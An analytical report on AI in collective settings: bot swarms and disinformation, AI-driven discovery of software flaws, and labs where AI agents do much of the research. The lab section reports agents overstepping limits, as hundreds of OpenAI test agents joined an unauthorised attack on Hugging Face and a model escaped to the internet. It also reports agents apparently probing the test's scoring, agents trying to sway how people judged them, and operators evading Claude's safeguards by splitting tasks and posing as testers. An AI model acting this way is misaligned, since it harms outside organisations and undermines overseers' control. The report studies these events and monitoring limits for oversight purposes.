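*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, lists signs that covert persuasion is becoming an industry. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 X accounts that impersonated Americans. Doublespeed, a start-up backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". Documents released by Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security describe how GoLaxy, a Chinese company, collects data, profiles people and builds AI personas for large operations. GoLaxy has denied building a bot network. The documents show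 at most what it planned or could do, not that its personas changed anyone's mind.

AI developers see a different part of these campaigns because operators leave traces when they use commercial models. In April 2025, Anthropic reported the documented case closest to a swarm, in which a commercial operator used its model Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. None of the content went viral. Hackenburg and colleagues say that campaigns and covert operations now hold two-way conversations with the public, citing Anthropic's September 2026 threat report among other sources. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that these countries have used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, but in mid-October it was unclear whether they were using them against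 the midterms. When operators run open-weight models on their own computers, developers cannot see what they do.

The best figures on the midterms come from Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring. UA.NEWS's *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, says that Cyabra studied about 274,000 posts on six races between 31 August and 19 October and judged about one in nine to be inauthentic. In Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by two candidates for governor. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If this figure refers to views of posts by real users, and if fake posts were as common on X as on the other platforms, a fake post drew about a sixtieth as many views as a real one. Cyabra noted that people were operating some of the profiles by hand. It could not say who ran the networks and had no evidence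 that they changed any votes.

The view counts of fake posts can also be fake. Digi24's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, a Romanian report, describes Bloomberg's analysis of 130 fake videos and newspaper front pages, many of them from a Russian campaign known as Matryoshka. Posts often gained tens or hundreds of thousands of apparent views in the first hour and then stopped gaining them, with very few likes or shares. One video had 35,000 views although its account had 35 followers. Many of the Storm-1516 video's 857,000 views may also have come from bots.

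Influence campaigns can also reach people through AI chatbots, a newer route that doesn't require followers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas. The video appeared on 20 October and was probably one of the two Storm-1516 videos. Someone who would ignore an unknown X account may believe the same claim from a search assistant. An AI system with no link to the operator can therefore also end up spreading a campaign's claims.

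Openly paid political advertising made with AI also grew. According to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle.

### The case for doubting large effects

People who see a message do not necessarily believe it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to pose as Americans, ran a large operation on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes the labour costs that constrained it. But cheaper posts would not have made its audience less concentrated, and Cyabra's figures suggest that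 the same problem persists in 2026.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already abundant, and a small group of people who distrust mainstream institutions consumed most of them. A larger or better-written supply would therefore change little. The argument is persuasive for fake news articles, which people can ignore. It applies less well to personas inside a hobby forum, whose readers did not come looking for propaganda, or to a chatbot that repeats a falsehood in answer to a neutral question.

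National averages can also hide harm to a few people. A journalist who receives thousands of abusive messages from AI personas may stop reporting even if the public's opinion of her never changes. Schroeder and colleagues warn that targets may withdraw from public life before investigators can tell a swarm from real critics. Fifty people might decide a local planning dispute, and no national survey would pick them up.

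Present evidence favours the sceptics on national elections. For small communities, the fear is largely untested, partly because researchers lack the necessary platform data. Exaggerated warnings can also do harm, because people who expect bots everywhere may dismiss real opponents as fake, which is what some operators want.

### Remedies and real grassroots movements

Schroeder and colleagues' first remedy is to look for improbable coordination. A thousand accounts may never repeat a sentence, but if they keep changing subject at the same moment, they are unlikely to be independent. This method doesn't require deciding which opinions are true. Detection may also be easier because agents built on the same model tend to write alike, as seen in the nearly uniform opinions on the deliberation site Habermolt.

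Swarms are hard to distinguish from real movements, which also coordinate. A union or a patients' group sends its members talking points and asks them all to post on the same evening. Suppose a platform examines 10,000 sudden bursts of activity, of which 100 come from swarms. A detector that catches 90% of swarms and wrongly flags 2% of genuine bursts would flag 90 swarms and 198 real movements, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Swarms can also learn to imitate grassroots activity, and platforms that lower the detection threshold to catch them will flag even more real people.

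The damage from a false positive depends on what the platform does next. Deleting a protest movement's accounts on the eve of a march could destroy the movement, and a government could demand the deletions for that purpose. Pausing automatic recommendations of the accounts while a person checks them would do less harm, although even a day's delay can matter. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to deal with errors. Before a platform relies on a detector, independent auditors should also measure how often it flags campaigns known to be genuine.

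Better evidence of where content and accounts come from would make it more expensive to run thousands of personas. One proposal is cryptographic proof that an account belongs to a person, without revealing which person. Such proof would also protect systems such as Community Notes, where personas could pose as raters with opposing views. But it would have done little about the influencers in the Storm-1516 campaign, who had real audiences, or about people who run fake profiles by hand. A verification system could also harm dissidents if it leaked their identities.

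The proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of academic groups, civil-society organisations and international institutions that share evidence and publish verified reports. The 2025 preprint described an observatory backed by the United Nations, while the *Science* article proposes a distributed network, which would be harder for one government to control. Several research groups have already worked on the October videos, so common standards could make attribution faster and more credible. But the observatory could not remove content, and its reports might come too late. X had suspended the account that first posted the videos by late the next day, but one video had already received most of its reported views.

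Cutting the revenue from fake engagement could work more quickly against commercial operators. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for swarm content, discount synthetic likes and views when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Lost revenue would not deter a government, but discounted engagement would, because the bots' first shares would no longer push a post into other people's feeds. A real movement that the detector misjudged would only lose some amplification and would keep its accounts and followers. Platforms have little reason to do this voluntarily, because inflated engagement helps them sell advertising, so the article suggests excluding them from advertising markets or app stores if they refuse. That penalty would need its own safeguards, because a hostile government could use it to punish a platform that hosts its critics.

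## Finding software flaws for defence or attack

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner would forbid, such as release private files. A flaw is easier to test than the effect of an influence campaign, so the uncertainty is about who finds it first and how quickly users install the repair. Defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw, and AI systems now find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

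A loose collective secures the software that most computers share. Much of it is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code. Maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Outside researchers report flaws, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, and companies that build products on the code also test it. AI systems now search the code, write reports and suggest repairs, called patches.

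A typical example is curl, a free tool that moves data across the internet and runs in cars, phones, televisions and medical devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. It has only a handful of core maintainers.

### Who gains when a flaw becomes known

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers know about but the developers do not. Telling the developers removes the attackers' advantage, but telling the public also informs attackers who had missed the flaw. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives the usual case for disclosure, which is that attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, while a patch is fairly easy to write, usually solves the problem completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

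Eric Rescorla doubted the first of these claims in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a paper from the mid-2000s. If a program has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, fixing a flaw does little to hinder attackers, while announcing it tells them about a flaw they probably hadn't found. Older data partly support him. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9% in young software and by 0.8% in mature products.

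### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that Rescorla's argument can hold at first and fail later. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attack and protection, and they asked how it changes when both sides invest more. In their model, a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D:

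flaws open to attack = A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find the same share s, attackers are left with an average of 100 × s × (1 − s) flaws that defenders have not repaired. At s = 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have on average repaired one of them, which leaves 9. The number rises to 25 at s = 0.5, then falls to 9 at s = 0.9 and about 1 at s = 0.99, because defenders have repaired nearly everything attackers could find. Better search tools for both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

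The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number found rises in proportion to effort until none are left. It also treats a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it, which is the assumption that matters most in 2026. If, by the time attackers strike, users have installed patches for only a share p of the flaws defenders found, and the missing patches are spread at random, the number of flaws open to attack is 100 × s × (1 − ps).

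| Share of flaws each side finds | All finds patched in time | 90% patched in time | 50% patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

The number of open flaws peaks at s = 1/(2p). If users install patches for half or fewer of the flaws found, that peak is at or beyond s = 1, so defenders never benefit when both sides search harder.

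The number of flaws may not be fixed either. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how flaws could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another between any two, so no search would come close to finding them all. Developers also keep adding code. Stenberg counts about eleven changes to curl a day, any of which could introduce a mistake.

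However, similar search tools would help defenders, who would be more likely to have already repaired the flaws that attackers find. This differs from a panel of AI models, where shared errors weaken the group. At s = 0.5, independent searchers leave 25 flaws open, but only 10 would remain if defenders had already repaired 80% of the attackers' finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might overlap in this way. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg describes AI-assisted reporters sending curl very detailed duplicates, which is some sign of such overlap, but nobody has measured it between attackers' and defenders' AI tools.

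### What defenders have found and repaired

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code. According to CyberScoop, the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, the language used for curl and much other basic software. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so attackers can download them too.

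A newer programme gave defenders a head start instead. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Participants could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, says about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. The browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

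Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Press reports often cite 97 patches, a figure that covers flaws of every severity. The Cloud Security Alliance compares this with 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 projects, a repair rate of 6%. Five months into the project, according to the security company VulnCheck (2026), Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to maintainers without a confirmed fix. VulnCheck calculates that 0.8% of all findings had been fixed. This is a harsh measure,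 since maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. Even among the 2,298 flaws that were fixed or awaiting a confirmed fix, the rate was only about 9%.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the gap suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In May, the company had given some reasonable explanations for the gap: maintainers had not had much time, some fix flaws without announcing it, and others were so overloaded that they asked for fewer reports. But these explanations do not answer the objection about details. Some severity ratings come from Claude, and outsiders cannot check a flaw that Anthropic has not disclosed.

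Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that most open-source fixes depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with outsiders.

### How AI reports overwhelmed curl

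The curl project started a bug bounty in April 2019, and by 2025 people were using language models to produce long, confident reports of flaws that did not exist. Someone hoping for a payment could generate a report in minutes, but a maintainer might need hours to disprove it. In LWN's *Stenberg*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg describes "a serious mental toll".

LWN also reports that when curl required reporters to declare their use of AI, three or four did so and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could return with new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Stenberg did know of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

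By spring the false reports had almost disappeared, but the workload kept growing. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that he was working more than ever. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and over twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend. Better reports take longer to deal with because maintainers cannot dismiss them. Stenberg writes in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had prompted two to three hundred fixes in curl within about ten months, but that only a dozen or so concerned confirmed security flaws.

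An automated scan in November shows that a report can be accurate and still waste time. Curl had joined a free Anthropic service that checks open-source code, and it received 45 claimed security flaws in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security flaw. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a security flaw, which lowered the second figure.

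The effort did make curl safer. By late November, its maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, including one so serious that they brought a release forward by several weeks. But they had stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover. Stenberg knows of no attack that resulted from the break, although he acknowledges it may be too early to tell.

### Crowds and AI systems on the attacking side

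The best-known crowd of volunteer attackers is the IT Army of Ukraine. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister invited volunteers to a Telegram channel that listed Russian targets. The channel soon had around 300,000 subscribers, though nobody knows how many took part. Most participants helped overload websites, which takes far less skill than finding flaws. The security researcher Stefan Soesanto argued in 2022 that a smaller team, probably with links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services, did more advanced work behind the public crowd.

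Supporters see the IT Army as legitimate resistance to an invasion. Critics point out that its targets included banks and other civilian services, that volunteers abroad may have broken their own countries' laws, and that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities can lose their legal protection from attack. In October 2023 two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers, including a ban on attacking civilian targets. A spokesman for the IT Army said it would try to follow them, but a group that anyone can join has few ways to enforce rules on its members.

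Attackers who don't want to recruit a crowd publicly can use AI for labour instead. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, intervening perhaps four to six times per operation, while Claude searched for weaknesses, tested them and sorted stolen data. The operators evaded Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that looked innocent and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

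Several security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let others verify the campaign or look for the same intruders on their own networks. It also corrected a claim that the model made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when customers think they need it.

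Anthropic could see how the group used its service, so its claim that the misuse happened is more credible than the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on how one counts work. A person who makes five decisions may contribute more to an operation than a model that takes thousands of routine steps. The campaign still had a hostile operator who could have stopped it, unlike the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

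### Disclosure and access

Coordinated disclosure is the oldest of these governance methods. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and by convention waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. This works well when few others are likely to find the flaw in the meantime. If many people run similar AI tools on the same code, someone else may find it within the 90 days, and maintainers with hundreds of reports may not work through them all in that time.

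Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help assess and repair them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws, so he keeps more serious reports private. This is a sensible way to ration the maintainers' attention, provided they judge severity correctly.

Disclosure can also cover the tools that find flaws. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a US government clearinghouse to receive early reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies that would have to defend against those capabilities. The agencies could then prepare before a model becomes widely available.

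Graded access gives trusted defenders the strongest models first. The Garfinkel and Dafoe formula shows why this could help. If attackers find 10% of 100 flaws and defenders find and repair 50%, only five remain open to attack, compared with 25 when both sides find half. This lead is temporary, and Anthropic expected other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. If attackers later also find half the flaws, the number open to attack rises to 25 unless defenders have used the time to repair more.

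Choosing whom to trust is difficult too. Glasswing expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and on 6 October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for verified security professionals. But a hospital or a small water company may have no staff who could use such a model even with permission. Propelex (2026), a security vendor, mentions a group of Discord users who gained unauthorised access to Mythos in early preview. The 2025 espionage group's cover story shows why a provider has to verify who its users are rather than rely on what they say they are doing. Export controls on cyber tools are meant to limit access in a similar way at national borders.

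### Paying for repairs and getting them installed

Bug bounties pay people to find flaws. AI has made finding them easy, but maintainers have little time to check and repair them. Even before the current flood of reports, *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, research from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, concluded that bounties work best for less mature software. It found that paying for better discovery tools was a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of zero-days. That advice now needs to cover repair as well, because better discovery tools only add to the backlog if nobody has time to write the patches.

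Commercial users have shown little interest in paying. Curl kept supporting its paying customers during the July break, which should have given worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and Stenberg's other posts from that period. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers process reports, and ThreatCluster's *Forrester Anthropic's Mythos and Project Glasswing* puts Anthropic's donation to open-source security at $4 million. Divided equally among the 281 projects that had received its reports by May, this would be about $14,000 each, not enough to pay for a full-time maintainer. Companies that profit from the software or from scanning it could pay for repairs in proportion to their use or to the number of reports they send.

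Faster patching matters most in the days after a flaw is disclosed. Rescorla cites a study in which the total number of break-ins through a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. If that pattern holds, half of the break-ins in the first four weeks would happen in the first week. Automatic updates can reach phones and browsers that quickly, but operators of hospitals and power stations often have to test a patch first, because a faulty one could shut down equipment.

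Some users cannot install the patch. Staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's code that their scanner had found on a Windows computer. He could not, because another company's application had installed it and only that company knew how it had built the file. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software that defenders can search for flaws but cannot reliably patch. Software licences would have to change before customers could repair such programs themselves. Until then, customers can disconnect the affected machines or restrict access to them, which protects even against unreported flaws.

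## AI laboratories where agents outnumber staff

Companies that build the most capable AI models use them to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI, a trend that could end in a system designing its own successor without human help. For now, people choose the goals, and agents write code, run experiments and monitor other agents, so the laboratory is a human-AI collective. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company, and OpenAI recognised its part in this only after the victim had gone public. This happened even though a laboratory should be the easiest kind of collective to supervise, because it has a single employer that controls every member, unlike Community Notes or a forecasting site.

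### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its use of AI agents for research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing this work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

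"Leads" is level AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, which leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3 itself. None was at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution.

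Anthropic took its evidence from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Such records leave out much of what people work out in conversation or in their heads, so a rater that relies on them may give the AI too much credit. If that bias stayed constant, it would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February.

The agents also work mostly on making AI more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

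### Whether the laboratory moves faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside test of what this automation achieves. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined confidential data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

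The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for a whole company. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how large the gap can be. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

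overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes the work it helps with 12 times faster (s = 12), it has to speed up about 55% of the company's work to double the company's overall speed. The remaining 45% would limit the company to 2.2 times its old speed even if AI did its share instantly. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### What human reviewers can get through

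The best evidence on this bottleneck comes from an ordinary software company, where *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they take effect.

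The average active developer wrote 44.3 changes in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI does not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's progress with that of co-workers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

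The company's total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, and the company coped mainly by moving review to AI.

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
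| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the shift because the total number of changes also grew. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its old size, so the number of such changes rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

Developers did not later reverse a larger share of the changes, so quality did not visibly collapse. But He and colleagues caution that many defects do not lead to a reversal, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Their results come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so they regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry.

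The same problem is much larger at a frontier laboratory. Suppose each of 30,000 agents makes one decision an hour that a person ought to check, and each check takes two minutes. The checking would occupy 1,000 reviewers at all times, so the laboratory would have to employ 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks. Anthropic's monitors screened more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 an hour for each of 30,000 agents. Checking all of them by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 45,000 reviewers at any moment.

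Reviewers could check a sample instead. In the one-an-hour example, ten people can keep up with a 1% sample in which each decision is selected independently. But if 50 decisions are faulty, the chance of selecting at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a 5.8% sample and 58 reviewers. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, they will catch at least one fault in a 1% sample 22% of the time.

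Sampling agents is also much better at detecting widespread misbehaviour than a lone rogue agent. If reviewers select 1% of the agents at random and read everything those agents did, they have a 39% chance of finding at least one of 50 agents that each made a single faulty decision, but only a 1% chance of finding one agent that made all 50.

Anthropic uses AI for nearly all of its monitoring. One system screens every action before it happens. In August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. Another system examines records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, so human reviewers depend on automated review to select the right ones. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the screening system misses most misbehavior.

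Correlated errors are a particular danger in these laboratories because copies of one model tend to miss the same faults. A monitor that uses a different model or simple fixed rules would add more protection than another thousand copies, provided it makes different errors.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on practice targets in a closed environment, where each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

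The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hugging Face was therefore not the only outside organisation affected, though the count may include minor incidents that were not break-ins.

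### Supervision, incentives or group behaviour

One explanation is that OpenAI supervised the agents badly. The test environment should have kept them apart, and someone should have noticed when 1,200 of them began to work together. A random 1% sample of the agents would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers, so an attack of this size was detectable with modest effort, if someone had read the sampled agents' records in time and understood them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which also supports this explanation. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

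Poor supervision explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Training that rewards high scores can produce agents that look for any route to a high score, and information about the scorer helps every agent that has it. If this is the main cause, better isolation will block one route, but the agents will still have a reason to look for others.

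Michael Morris, who studies how groups form norms, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents showed a new kind of group behaviour by forming a tribe. Members of a tribe react to their neighbours, as ants and birds do in a swarm, but also develop shared norms, ideals and institutions. The agents agreed on commands for acting as a unit, considered using up their own computing budgets on experiments that would benefit only others, and tried to influence how people would later judge them. Morris says these behaviours emerged spontaneously, in the same order as in human evolution.

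"Tribe" may be the wrong word for this striking behaviour. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing about teams, rules and loyalty, so they can reproduce these patterns without anything like a tribal instinct. Morris notes that Anthropic's researchers had already seen many such behaviours in experiments that encouraged complex collaboration. A laboratory can act without first deciding whether such a group counts as an agent in its own right.

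In a second incident at OpenAI, in September, a single research model gained limited access to the internet. The published accounts do not mention a group, so incentives and weak supervision are enough to cause an escape. The group mattered more for the scale of the July attack, because one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others. Tests of single agents would miss this effect, so laboratories also have to test agents in large numbers and monitor what they share.

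### Two pauses, both over

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had suspended frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. This pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. It lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

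The second pause followed the September incident and covered OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it ended on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some attempts succeeded, and OpenAI made repairs in response. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

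The same exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used by popular web software. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only later. The search therefore helped OpenAI secure its own laboratory but also found something valuable to an attacker.

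OpenAI used the pauses to fix specific faults, but METR and Redwood had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. The pauses were too short to slow the field much, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Anthropic kept accelerating during the months when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

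Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. METR's autumn assessment does not show that this programme has begun. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described the assessment as separate work that started well before the promise, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

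The assessment shows the limits of access when the company controls publication. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the reasons for the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable because knowledge of how to accelerate AI research is dual-use. A second independent team with the same access could test METR's interpretation without making the redacted material public.

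Outside access would also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anthropic's risk reports serve a similar purpose, and an outside review of one has already exposed a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

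*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying by November that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood. A threshold does little good if the company can continue the work while disputing whether it has crossed the threshold, so the policy also has to specify who decides and what happens in the meantime. Audit laws could settle both questions from outside the company.

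In a smaller step towards openness, OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and released the first six. The reports should help other laboratories look for the same problems, although they can cover only the incidents OpenAI notices.

### The White House accord and a common measure

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so its main value may be as a public promise that outsiders can hold the companies to.

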